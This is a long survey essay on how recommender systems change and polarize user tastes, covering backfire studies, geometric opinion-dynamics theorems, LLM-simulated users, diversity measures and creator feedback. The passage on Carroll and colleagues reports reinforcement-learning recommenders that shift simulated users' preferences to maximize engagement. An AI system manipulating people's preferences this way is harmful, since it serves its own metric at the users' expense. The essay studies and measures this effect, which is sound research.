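Other researchers have looked for a backfire effect, in which contrary information strengthens the belief it contradicts. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported cases of it in 2010. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published tests of corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and reported no reliable backfire. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found none either in three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty.

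The evidence therefore supports only part of the spherical rule. People judge agreeable evidence more favorably, but they don't generally move away from evidence they dislike. If we remove that movement from the rule, a user who rates an item −0.2 stays at −0.2 however often the system shows it. These experiments concern political facts and arguments, so they are indirect evidence about taste in films or music.

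### Learning the rule from choices

A platform could try to learn an update rule from its records instead of assuming one. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on lists of recommended items and users' choices from them. The network uses a user's history to estimate the probability of each possible next preference vector. To predict choices from this estimate, the researchers assumed a choice model in which people more often choose items with higher affinity. Training adjusts the network to make the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

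The network forecasts the effect of a new policy by predicting a choice, adding it to the history and repeating. This requires data from varied past policies, because the new policy may lead users into situations that the old ones never produced.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that the system can satisfy more easily. They compared myopic policies, which optimize only the next choice, with reinforcement learning, which optimizes the long-run total. They scored the chosen items by the users' preferences at the time of each choice, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalized versions were also trained to score well on the last two measures.

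| Policy | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but raised the score under those initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

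These figures come from training and scoring with full access to the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same ordinary policy with the learned network, they got 5.58 for current preferences and 1.28 for initial ones. The network underestimated the shift, but it still ranked the penalized policy higher on the sum of the three scores.

The simulation shows that such manipulation is possible, but not how common it is. To give the policy an incentive to change people, Carroll and colleagues made some preferences easier to exploit. With real users, they would also need the right choice model. In their tests, a wrong choice model predicted held-out choices less accurately, which gives a platform at least one observable warning sign.

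### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers now use language models to simulate users. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) builds agents on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent has an age, occupation and personality inferred from a real person's ratings, and a memory of what it has watched and liked. Given a list of films, half of which that person had rated, the agents classified each film as rated or unrated with 79% accuracy.

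Bougie and Watanabe also tested for the mere exposure effect. They showed 50 agents only action and horror films, and asked them to rate 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Ratings for action and horror rose, particularly after 20 pages, while very different genres tended to get lower ratings. They present this as a replication of the effect but call for further validation.

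This result is weak evidence about people. The experiment had no human comparison group, and the agents consult their memories when they rate films, so the design could produce the increase. GPT-4o-mini may also have learned about mere exposure from its training text. The test of how human the agents seemed used GPT-4o as the judge.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that agents reported higher satisfaction when told they were more active users. They changed only this instruction, which should affect how long an agent browses but not what it likes. On film data, the average satisfaction of SimUSER's agents rose from 4.85 to 7.12 out of 10. When nine in ten recommendations were poor matches, highly active agents still reported 6.03, more than less active agents reported for much better lists. In contrast, the more active real users in the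 same data gave lower ratings.

To correct this, Kim and colleagues added instructions, including one that forces an agent to leave after two poor pages in a row. This may make the simulator more useful, but its exit behavior partly reflects a rule the researchers wrote.

Simulated users have done better at predicting engagement. SimUSER's estimates matched the results of 55 real experiments with food recommendations more closely than two rival simulators' estimates did. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) also used 55 such experiments and reports that agents behave more like people when they have a realistic daily-life context. But predicting which recommender people will use more is different from predicting how their tastes will change. To test an update rule, researchers would need to give people and agents the same sequence of recommendations and compare how their ratings of other items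 change.

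## How shared content polarizes a population

Biased assimilation can drive two people apart even if they see exactly the same thing. Suppose a system keeps showing one item to two users whose preference vectors lie at 80° and 100° from it, and 20° from each other. The first likes the item slightly, with an affinity of 0.17, and the second dislikes it by the same amount. Under the spherical update rule with η = 0.1, their angles to the item change as follows:

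| Showings | First user | Second user | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80° | 100° | 20° |
| 10 | 65° | 115° | 49° |
| 20 | 40° | 140° | 100° |
| 30 | 18° | 162° | 144° |
| 50 | 3° | 177° | 174° |

Two users who start at 40° and 80° would both have ended up at the item. Showing the item repeatedly makes the preferences of everyone who starts out liking it converge on the item, and everyone else's on its exact opposite.

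### Random content for everyone

Hązła and colleagues prove that polarization does not require a repeated item. In their basic setting, each round brings a new item that points in a random direction, and everyone sees it. Then for any number of topics from two up, any η > 0 and any starting preferences, every pair of users satisfies one of these with probability 1:

‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ → 0 or ‖pᵢ + pⱼ‖ → 0

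The population ends up as either one group or two groups with exactly opposite tastes. Each new item still shifts tastes, but two opposite groups stay opposite.

The proof tracks the angle between two users. A random item is as likely to turn a user one way as the other, so with two topics each user's average turn is zero. Hązła and colleagues check that the users never turn past each other or past exact opposition, so the average change in the angle between them is also zero. This makes the angle a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Hązła and colleagues extend the argument to more topics by looking at the plane that contains the two users.

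A martingale that stays within fixed limits, here 0° and 180°, converges with probability 1. The angle must converge to 0° or 180°, because at any angle in between, the next item always has some minimum chance of changing the angle by some minimum amount.

The martingale property makes the average final angle equal the starting angle, so two users end up opposed with probability (starting angle)/180°. This probability is 11% for users who start 20° apart and 50% for users who start at right angles. If everyone else starts on the arc between two users who are 20° apart, the whole population ends in full agreement the other 89% of the time, which also counts as polarization under the theorem.

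Two camps of similar size form if every starting taste is as common as its opposite. With 1,000 users chosen at random from such a population, each camp has about 470 to 530 members 95% of the time. The average angle between users stays the same because the pairs that converge offset the pairs that separate, so a study that measured only average disagreement would find no effect.

### How unrelated opinions become linked

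Political scientists use the term issue alignment for a correlation between people's opinions on separate issues. A population can be deeply divided without it. If everyone holds a strong view on each of ten issues, but those views are independent of one another, two random people still agree on about five of them. Once the users on the sphere have split into two opposite camps, a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on all the others.

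Hązła and colleagues show how an advertiser can cause this by accident. Their 500 simulated users have opinions on three topics and no opinion about a new product. The advertisement ties the product to the first topic, with item vector (0.66, 0, 0, 0.75), and η is 1. Take two users who disagree about the first topic but share a strong view on the second:

| Advertisements seen | One user | The other user |
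|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.66, 0, 0.25) | (−0.71, 0.66, 0, −0.25) |
| 5 | (0.69, 0.06, 0, 0.72) | (−0.69, 0.06, 0, −0.72) |

People's opinions of the product now follow their opinions on the first topic, and the view they once shared has almost disappeared. Later advertisers can exploit this new correlation. If people who like electric cars already tend to be liberal, the next car advertisement can appeal to other liberal values, which strengthens the correlation.

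### Influencers with a goal

The advertiser in this example repeated one message. Hązła and colleagues also consider an influencer who can send everyone any sequence of messages and wants as many users as possible to converge to a target opinion. The influencer can bring k users to the target if and only if some open hemisphere, meaning half of the sphere without its edge, contains k of them at the start. The influencer first gathers those users around the center of the hemisphere, then moves them together to the target, using intermediate messages if the target is far away.

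The choice of target affects how long the process takes but not how many users the influencer can win. If users start out evenly spread over the sphere, the best strategy wins about half of them, and so does repeating any single message. The other half end up exactly opposed to the target.

In an unevenly spread population, the hard part is finding the hemisphere that contains the most users. Even if one hemisphere contains 99% of users, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one with appreciably more than half, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result applies when users have opinions on many topics, because with only a few, a computer can check all the relevant hemispheres.

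An influencer who can send only one message may gain by dividing people. Hązła and colleagues consider two users who have no opinion of a new product, again with η = 1. The users' affinity, meaning the inner product of their preference vectors, starts at −0.5. The best message for winning both gives each a product opinion of 0.22 and raises their affinity to −0.13. The best message for winning just one gives that user an opinion of 0.33 and the other −0.21, and lowers their affinity to −0.63. The influencer can sell to both if people buy at an opinion of 0.2, but has to choose one and antagonize the other if people buy only at 0.3.

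The paper also models two competing influencers, but their competition doesn't keep opinions spread out. Each influencer repeats a fixed message regardless of what the other says, and one is chosen at random to speak in each round. If the angle between the messages is less than 90°, nearly every user ends up in the wedge between them or in the opposite wedge. (For a larger angle, we can replace one message with its opposite, which has the same effect.)

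Hązła and colleagues prove full polarization within these wedges when the two messages are close enough, which at η = 0.1 means less than 46° apart. Their simulations suggested that it also happens at wider angles, and this follows from Harry Furstenberg's 1963 theorem on products of random matrices. Rescaling does not affect direction, so we can ignore it and treat each message as multiplying every preference vector by a fixed matrix. If the messages are neither parallel nor perpendicular, the theorem implies that this random multiplication turns users toward the same line.

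### When the camps keep changing

Perpendicular messages behave differently, as Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, show. They consider items that each concern exactly one topic, with every topic equally likely. An item about a topic multiplies that entry of the preference vector by 1 + η before rescaling, so the order of the items doesn't matter. After Nᵢ items about topic i, the user's preference vector is proportional to

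((1 + η)^N₁ p₁, (1 + η)^N₂ p₂, …)

Two users have opinions on comedy and drama of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), so both like comedy but they disagree about drama. At η = 0.1, their opinions are 7° apart after both have been shown 30 more comedies than dramas, and 173° apart after 30 more dramas than comedies. Whenever the counts are equal, both users return to their original opinions, which are 90° apart.

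The lead changes hands infinitely often, so the two users keep switching between near agreement and near opposition, but they are in between less and less often. After 10,000 items, there is about a 25% chance that the lead is 30 or less, and after a million items the chance is about 2.5%. Gaitonde and colleagues call this weak polarization, because the probability of finding the users far from both agreement and opposition tends to zero. In strong polarization, which Hązła and colleagues proved for random content, the users eventually stay close to either agreement or opposition.

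This example requires all topics to come up equally often. If one comes up more often than the others, it eventually dominates everyone's preferences, and the population splits permanently into those who originally liked it and those who didn't.

Gaitonde and colleagues also prove strong polarization in two variants of the model. In the signed model, every user moves by a fixed multiple of the item vector, toward it if they like the item and away from it if they dislike it, however mildly, as a voter must choose for or against a candidate. In the party model, an issue divides people into two sides, and everyone moves toward the opinions of their own side and away from those of the other. The result for the party model assumes a chain of influence from every user to every other.

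Both results hold for any number of topics. The items need not be uniformly random, as long as the probability of each set of directions is within fixed factors of its share of the sphere. The proofs show that the chance of polarizing is at least the same positive constant from every starting point. A general theorem then implies that the chance is 1.

### Users who influence each other

Polarization can also arise without broadcast content. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (Alidou, Baligács et al., 2024) studies a model in which users meet in random pairs and one treats the other's preference vector as the item. It proves that with two topics, the population polarizes with probability 1 unless it starts out separable. A separable population consists of two groups that never affect each other, because every preference vector in one is at exactly 90° to every vector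 in the other.

The proof relies on reaching a moment when reversing the tastes of some users would give every pair a positive affinity. From then on, the widest angle between any two of these adjusted tastes never grows, and it shrinks to zero with probability 1. With two topics, some sequence of at most K meetings always leads to such a moment, where K does not depend on the starting tastes. Any sequence of K meetings has a positive chance of happening next, so one that works eventually happens.

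With three or more topics, no such K exists. Three people's tastes can then be nearly at right angles to one another, like those of comedy, horror and opera fans with little interest in each other's genres. Suppose the first person has a small affinity ε with each of the other two, who have an affinity of −ε with each other. Reversing one person's tastes changes the sign of two affinities, so no set of reversals makes all three positive. Meetings must first change one of the signs, but people with nearly unrelated tastes hardly influence each other, so the smaller ε is, the more meetings this takes.

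In simulations, populations escaped from such near-standstills, and Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) prove in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* that populations always do, again unless the starting configuration is separable. In the proof, they sort a nearly motionless population into clusters, with tastes almost the same or almost opposite inside each cluster and almost perpendicular between clusters. They track the logarithms of the largest affinity between clusters and the largest remaining discrepancy inside one. On this scale, movement is visible even when affinities are tiny, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.0011 counts as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.011.

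The population leaves the standstill with probability 1, and with probability at least 0.7 it does so while the clusters are still tight. Two clusters can then merge. There are never more clusters than topics, so repeated merging eventually leaves only one cluster, in which all tastes are the same or opposite. The theorem doesn't give the speed of this process, and it requires that any two people can meet, so it doesn't cover a social network in which people hear only from their contacts.

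### A threshold for bias

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily, and the Dynamics of Polarization*, do model a network. Each user has an opinion x between 0 and 1 on a single issue. If s is the average opinion of the user's contacts and w is the weight the user gives to their own opinion, then

new x = (wx + xᵇs) / (w + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s))

The exponent b measures bias. At b = 0, the user averages without favoring either side. As b rises, a user whose opinion is above 0.5 gives more weight to support for their own side and less to support for the other.

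Dandekar and colleagues model two equal-sized groups whose opinions start equally far from 0.5, on opposite sides, with h times as many ties within groups as between them. If b, the strength of biased assimilation, is at least 1 and h is greater than 1, one group's opinions move to 1 and the other's to 0. If b is below 2/(h + 1), everyone converges to 0.5. Between these thresholds, the groups continue to disagree but do not reach the extremes. With h = 3, the lower threshold is 0.5, and at b = 0.6 the groups settle at about 0.88 and 0.12. Without biased assimilation, a preference for similar contacts delays agreement but does not prevent it.

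We can apply the same rule to a shared feed by letting s be the feed's average stance. A balanced feed, with s = 0.5, brings everyone to 0.5 if b is below 1 and drives people to the two extremes if b is above 1. A completely one-sided feed brings everyone to its side, except anyone who starts exactly at the opposite extreme. In the spherical model, by contrast, a one-sided message splits the population.

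The network rule therefore doesn't require people to move away from a message they dislike, so it is easier to reconcile with the experiments on biased assimilation, which found little sign of such movement. The weak polarization in the 1993 repeat of the death penalty experiment would fit a value of b close to 1, but it could also mean that people gave the evidence little weight.

### What the polarization theorems depend on

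The two users in the advertising example would move in opposite directions even if their preference vectors were not rescaled to a fixed length. Without rescaling, their opinions of the product after five advertisements would be about 9.2 and −9.2, and their shared view on the second topic would still be 0.8. With rescaling, that shared view weakens as their disagreement about the product grows. In simulations, Hązła and colleagues found similar behavior with two other ways of measuring length.

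Repulsion from disliked content matters much more. Without it, the user at 100° in the opening example stays there while the other converges to the item, so they end up 100° apart instead of 180°. With random content, removing repulsion reverses the result. An item pulls the camp that likes it toward itself and leaves the other camp where it was, so the two camps don't stay opposite. With two topics, we can measure the angle from one user to another around the full circle, from 0° to 360°. The average change in this angle is still zero, but the angle can now settle only at 0° or 360°, which both mean full agreement.

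The same argument applies if disliked items repel users even slightly less than liked items attract them, although agreement may then take a very long time. Polarization by random content thus depends on an exact balance between attraction and repulsion, at least with two topics. Polarization by pairwise exchange is more robust because once two camps are exactly opposite, every opinion a user can hear lies along the same line and doesn't change the user's own. The 2024 theorem for two topics allows the two strengths to differ. Alidou and colleagues also simulated 100 users with four topics and an attraction nine times as strong as the repulsion, and over 1,000 runs the users typically split into two groups of similar size.

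None of these geometric models has an anchor. We can add one to the opening example by including 0.1 times the starting preference vector in each update before rescaling. The two users then settle at about 51° and 129° from the item, which leaves them 79° apart, compared with 20° at the start and 180° without an anchor. With random content, two users with different anchors can't converge to the same taste, because their anchors would pull them apart as soon as they agreed.

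The theorems also describe what happens after infinitely many rounds. Hązła and colleagues call convergence "quite fast", but this depends heavily on η. For two users who are already close and see random content on two topics, the logarithm of the angle between them changes per round by an average of

log(1 + η) − 2 log(1 + η/2)

which is roughly −η²/4 when η is small. At η = 1, the angle typically shrinks tenfold in about 20 rounds. At η = 0.1, the same reduction takes about 1,000 rounds, while 50 showings of a single repeated item were enough to bring the users in the opening example within 6° of complete opposition.

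## How personalized content changes the spread of tastes across users

When everyone sees the same items, biased assimilation can push a population toward two opposite tastes. A personalized recommender shows different items to different users, so their tastes can settle into more than two groups. Suppose four users have preference vectors at angles of 5°, 15°, 45° and 75°, and the catalogue has three items, A at 0°, B at 40° and C at 80°. If the system always shows each user the nearest item, then under the spherical update rule the first two users' preferences converge to A, the third's to B and the fourth's to C.

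Now let popularity influence the choice. After the first round, the system shows each user the item with the highest

score = affinity + w × (item's share of the previous round's views)

With η = 0.1, the users end up at these angles:

| Starting taste | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 15° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 45° | 40° | 0° | 0° |
| 75° | 80° | 80° | 0° |
| Average angle between users (40° at the start) | 47° | 40° | 0° |

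At w = 2, the third user switches to A in the second round because A had half the views in the first. A then has three quarters of the views, so the fourth user switches to A in the third round and the three clusters merge into one.

As with random content, the average angle does not reflect some of these changes. Without popularity, it grows even though the first two users become identical. At w = 1, it ends where it began, even though three of the four users end up agreeing completely.

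Tastes also change more slowly than consumption. At w = 2, all four users watch the same item from the third round on, when the tastes of the first and last users are still 72° apart. The last user's taste comes within 5° of A only after about 40 showings of it. Consumption would become identical even if tastes were fixed.

### Similar behavior with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017; conference version 2018) simulated users with fixed tastes in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Every round, each of 100 users chose one item they had not chosen before. Their choice depended on how much they expected to enjoy the item and how high it ranked in the recommended list.

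They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users consumed divided by the number that either consumed. Two users who each consumed 50 items, 20 of them in common, score 20/80 = 0.25. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so they compared the overlap with that under an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would enjoy each item.

When the algorithms trained only once, users whom the system classified as similar became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. When the algorithms retrained every round on behavior they had influenced, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed the items. This happened with every method except random recommendation. Excess similarity also grew between randomly paired users, most strongly when the system recommended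 whatever was popular. The users who did worst relative to the ideal recommender tended to be those whose behavior had converged most with their nearest neighbor's.

*T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, reproduced the main pattern with 400 runs per algorithm. Its developers had to try several readings of the original description before they could reproduce it, so the result depends on some details of the simulation. They also note that the Jaccard index ignores how similar two different items are. For example, two people who watch different slapstick films have an overlap of zero.

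### The diversity paradox

Researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for recommendations that make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less so. Suppose three users each buy a different item twice. If a recommender leads all of them to buy the same two items once each, each user buys two different items instead of one, but the number of different items sold across all users falls from three to two.

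*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell with all but one of the recommenders it tested. Collective diversity fell by up to 28%, and similarity between users rose by up to 110%. Most of the gain in individual diversity came from medium and heavy buyers, while light buyers hardly changed.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated the feedback loop between recommendations and user choices, using purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm. Simulated users made each choice either from a list of 20 recommendations or on their own, from a mix of popular items, past favorites and unfamiliar items. The probability of using the list, called the adoption rate, ranged from 0 to 1. The simulation covered two years and retrained each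 of eight recommenders every month.

They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items have equal counts and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly everything. A higher Gini therefore means less diversity. At the end of the two years, the results depended on the data:

| As adoption rises from 0 to 1 | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Small changes, mostly upward at high adoption | Large rise |
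| Collective diversity | Falls with most recommenders | Changes little |
| Similarity between users | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by at most about 15% |

The recommenders may have differed because some recommended much less of the catalogue than others. In the paper's accuracy tests, the three that made Amazon users most alike recommended only 2%, 4% and 7% of the catalogue, while the other five recommended between 39% and 71%. SpectralCF recommended the least, about 25 of 1,448 items, so it showed everyone nearly the same list. On Last.fm, it recommended 57% of the catalogue and had little effect on who listened to what.

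When Barlacchi and colleagues instead held the adoption rate fixed and followed users month by month, individual diversity fell in both data sets at every rate. They conclude that the gains in individual diversity are illusory.

I don't think this follows. The adoption rates include zero, where nobody uses the recommendations, so something else must explain the decline. It may come from the model of unaided choice, which favors past favorites and popular items. To isolate the recommender's effect, we have to compare users with and without it at the same date, and individual diversity rose in that comparison.

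The measure may also produce part of the decline. It counts only items the user has already consumed, and the counts appear to accumulate. Someone who picks one item three-quarters of the time and another the rest of the time starts with a Gini of 0, because their history contains only the first purchase. Their Gini then approaches 0.25 without any change in habits. Because the measure leaves out items the user hasn't consumed, a low Gini can also mean that users spread their attention more evenly over old favorites. Barlacchi and colleagues say this happened with SpectralCF on Last.fm.

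Whether personalization concentrates consumption also depends on what it replaces. In a live test on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) compared readers given personalized recommendations with a control group. The personalized group scored about 4%, 44% and 49% lower on three daily measures of popularity bias and explored a broader range of articles each day. The test measured only reading, so it doesn't show whether anyone's interests changed.

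### When the system's estimates converge

A recommender's estimates of its users can also become more alike. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) reports that in simulations, moderate personalization brought the learned vectors of socially connected users closer together, while very strong personalization made users' vectors more individual and polarized.

Whether users' tastes appear to converge also depends on how spread is measured. Suppose the system estimates two users' taste vectors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), then adds 5 to every entry because both users consumed popular items, giving (6, 5) and (5, 6). The angle between the vectors drops from 90° to about 10°, but the distance between them is unchanged. Medepalli (2026), in *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback*, therefore subtracts the average user vector before measuring the spread.

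His theorem assumes that item vectors stay fixed and that all users draw the items they consume from the same popularity distribution. At each training step, the system updates its estimate u by

new u = (1 − ηλ)u + ηδ(consumed item − randomly chosen item)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the penalty on large entries, and δ measures how far the system is from ranking the consumed item correctly. The theorem treats δ as constant. Every user feels the same average pull toward popular items, so this pull cancels when we subtract the average user. What remains is the penalty, which shrinks differences, and the luck of which items each user happened to draw, which creates new ones. With a single feature, the variance V between users follows

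new V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²δ²Q

where Q is the variance of the randomly drawn item differences. If ηλ is small, V approaches ηδ²Q/2λ. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.5, this floor is 0.00125Q at λ = 0.1 and 1.25Q at λ = 0.0001. Spread collapses if it starts above the floor and grows if it starts below, so a strong penalty makes collapse much more likely. In the full theorem, Q is a matrix and the spread takes on its shape.

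The theorem is about learned vectors, not people's tastes, and its conclusion follows largely from its main assumption, because if everyone draws from the same distribution, the only differences left to learn are due to chance. Medepalli limits the result to "mainstream" users, whose histories are close enough to overall popularity, and bounds the error in a user's average item vector. With the cutoff he uses, the bound is about 2.45 times the length of the longest item vector. Two such averages can never differ by more than twice that length, so the bound is uninformative.

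In tests on MovieLens with fixed item vectors, the spread of users' estimated tastes shrank with a penalty of λ = 0.1 and grew with λ = 0.0001, as predicted. At the stronger penalty, the typical variance in each of the 64 dimensions fell to about 22% of its starting value, but a penalty that strong also ruins the recommendations. In a full feedback loop at the weaker, more realistic penalty, the spread of estimated tastes shrank slightly, even though users' recommendation lists became less similar.

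### Individual changes that surveys miss

Anyone who measures opinions directly can still miss the recommender's effect by looking only at the population. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, use the anchored update rule from the news-feed model, but let the recommended stance r be any number. In the case they solve exactly, each user gets a random first recommendation and the system repeats it forever. As before, the opinion settles between the starting opinion x₀ and r, at ax₀ + (1 − a)r, where a is the anchor's share of the total pull. Suppose starting opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve around zero, with standard deviation σ. The final opinions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ√(a² + (1 − a)²), while the typical (root-mean-square) change in one person's opinion is √2(1 − a)σ:

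| Anchor's share a | Final standard deviation | Typical individual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 1.41σ |
| 0.1 | 0.91σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | 0.91σ | 0.14σ |

Without an anchor, the distribution of opinions does not change, even though recommendations have completely replaced everyone's original opinion. The populations with a = 0.1 and a = 0.9 have the same final distribution, but individuals in the first moved nine times as far. Researchers could detect this difference by surveying the same people twice, but not by surveying a new sample each year.

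The exact match requires recommendations to have the same distribution as the starting opinions, and the recommender in this case does not adapt to users. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated a system that periodically tried new content and kept whatever the user had liked best. When the anchor was weak, they still found that individuals changed a lot while the population changed little. This difference shrank as the anchor grew stronger.

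The model can also be solved when every user gets a new random recommendation each round. If users give their current opinion 80% of the weight in each update and have no anchor, the standard deviation of their opinions ends up a third of that of the recommendations. A varied feed makes these users more alike because each averages over the same range of content. Recommending one fixed stance to each user preserves the differences between users, but chance determines who holds which opinion.

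### When poorly served users leave

The spread of tastes on a platform can also fall because people with unusual tastes stop coming. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a popular and a niche group whose tastes never change. The recommender predicts each visitor's group from a list of features and shows that group's content. Each group visits more often after correct predictions and less often after wrong ones. The recommender adapts faster than the users do and minimizes its average error over the people who visit, so a group that visits less has less influence on its predictions.

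Let p be the popular group's share of the population, v₁ and v₂ the visiting rates of the popular and niche groups, and m₁ and m₂ their average feature vectors. The niche group's visits decline when

p × v₁ × (m₁·m₂) > (1 − p) × v₂ × (m₂·m₂)

with both inner products adjusted for how much the features vary. If m₁·m₂ is half of m₂·m₂ and the visiting rates are equal, this happens once the popular group exceeds two thirds of the population. If the niche group's visiting rate then drops to half the other group's and the inner products stay the same, a popular share of one half is enough. Each departure therefore makes the next more likely. If the adjusted m₁·m₂ is always negative, the recommender can tell the groups apart well enough to keep both.

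A group can lose out even when it is as large as the other. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the "niche" group left because its features were less distinctive. When the popular group made up only a quarter of the population, both groups stayed.

Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. About half of the users who mostly played niche music went 30 days without activity, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the model, but niche listeners may have been less active to begin with or found less music they wanted in the catalogue.

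When users with different tastes leave at different rates, the mix of tastes in the remaining audience can change even if nobody's own taste does. For example, if 60 of 100 users prefer popular music and 40 prefer niche music, losing a quarter of the first group and half of the second leaves 45 popular listeners and 20 niche listeners. The niche share falls from 40% to 31%.

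## When content creators adapt too

In the models so far, the content stays the same, arrives at random or grows in quantity, but nobody changes it in response to the audience. On real platforms, creators see who watches them and adjust what they make. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models changes in both users' preferences and creators' content.

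### Users and creators who follow each other

Each creator makes one kind of content, with an item vector q of length 1, and each user has a preference vector p of length 1. In every round, the recommender picks one creator for each user. Then both sides update:

User: p̃ = p + η f q

Creator: q̃ = q + κ × average over the users reached of sign(p·q) p

The model rescales both results to length 1. The reaction f has the same sign as the affinity, and when f equals the affinity, the user follows the spherical rule of biased assimilation. The creator moves toward users who like the content and away from users who dislike it.

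Suppose η = κ = 0.1 and a creator at 0° reaches two users at 30° and 60°. The creator moves to 3.7° and the users to 27.7° and 57.6°. If the second user is at 120° instead, and so dislikes the content, the creator moves to −1°, which is away from both that user and the user at 30° who likes the content.

Lin and colleagues prove that if every user has at least some fixed probability ρ > 0 of seeing each creator in each round, then from almost any starting point all users and creators end up as close as we like to a single direction or to two opposite ones. This holds for any number of features. The proof also assumes that η is below 1/2, that the size of f is at least a fixed minimum L whenever the affinity is nonzero, and that creators move slowly enough, with κ ≤ ηL/2.

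The proof by Lin and colleagues relies mainly on the condition on ρ. They show that from almost any state, some sequence of recommendations leads to polarization. If that takes T rounds and there are m users, the sequence has probability at least ρ^(mT), because each of the mT recommendations has probability at least ρ. Polarization therefore happens eventually, as the escapes do in the model by Jiang and colleagues. Once the population has polarized, it stays that way.

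A softmax policy always meets the condition, with ρ = e^(−2β)/n for n creators. But the proof gives no useful estimate of speed. With 50 creators, 100 users and β = 1, it guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻²⁵⁷ for a single round of the required sequence. Lin and colleagues leave the speed an open question and study it by simulation.

### Why variety backfires and a shorter list helps

Platforms often add variety by mixing in random recommendations. When content is fixed, this shows users more of what exists. In the dual-influence model, it also guarantees that ρ is positive, so the theorem applies.

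For example, if there are two communities of creators and fans, one at 0° and one at 60°, nothing changes as long as users see only creators from their own community. If a user at 0° sees a creator from 60°, the user moves 2.4° toward the creator, and the creator moves 4.7° toward the user if nobody else saw the content that round. Enough of these encounters merge the communities. If the communities had started 120° apart, the encounters would have driven them toward opposite tastes.

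Top-k truncation prevents these encounters by recommending only the k creators with the highest affinity for each user. With six creators and k = 2, three separate communities of two creators each can last forever, because each user's two best matches are in that user's own community. Lin and colleagues prove that with n creators, stable states with n/k clusters (rounded down) exist, but they don't prove that a population will reach one.

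They tested this with 2,000 users and 2,000 creators whose starting vectors came from a two-tower model trained on MovieLens ratings. These are the results at β = 1:

| k | Average distance between creators | Variety within one user's recommendations | Tendency to polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (no cut) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
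| 10 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The last column is the average absolute affinity between two creators. It equals 1 if all creators are identical or exactly opposite. Randomly chosen directions in this 16-feature space would average about 0.20, so at k = 10 the creators were as spread out as random directions.

Average distance, a common measure of diversity, is misleading here. It rates the fully polarized population (1.00) as more diverse than the somewhat less polarized one at k = 1,000 (0.61), because creators in opposite camps are far apart. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues gave items a bonus for differing from a user's recent recommendations, a larger bonus increased both the average distance between creators and their tendency to polarize.

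Preserving clusters leaves individual users with little variety. At k = 500 and below, every user saw content that matched their taste almost perfectly but had no variety. Variety was hardly better without truncation, at 0.42, which is the value we get if seven in eight recommendations come from the user's own camp and the rest from the opposite one.

Another design hides every creator whose affinity with the user is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0, which removes only disliked content, the average distance between creators fell to 0.02. Nearly all creators were making the same thing, although Lin and colleagues call this severe polarization. This fits the earlier finding that biased assimilation without repulsion leads to agreement, since users who never see disliked content have nothing to move away from. A threshold of 0.707 preserved as much spread as the smallest values of k,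 while 0.866 preserved less.

In a separate simulation with artificial data, 50 creators and 100 users nearly always polarized within 1,000 rounds, even though the step sizes and reactions did not meet the theorem's conditions. Purely random recommendations polarized them fastest. Keeping some features of each user fixed, such as age, reduced polarization. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be one reason real platforms look less polarized than the theorem predicts. The MovieLens test is less realistic than it sounds, because it uses real data only for the starting point and its "creators" are films, which cannot change after release.

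### Users who also influence each other

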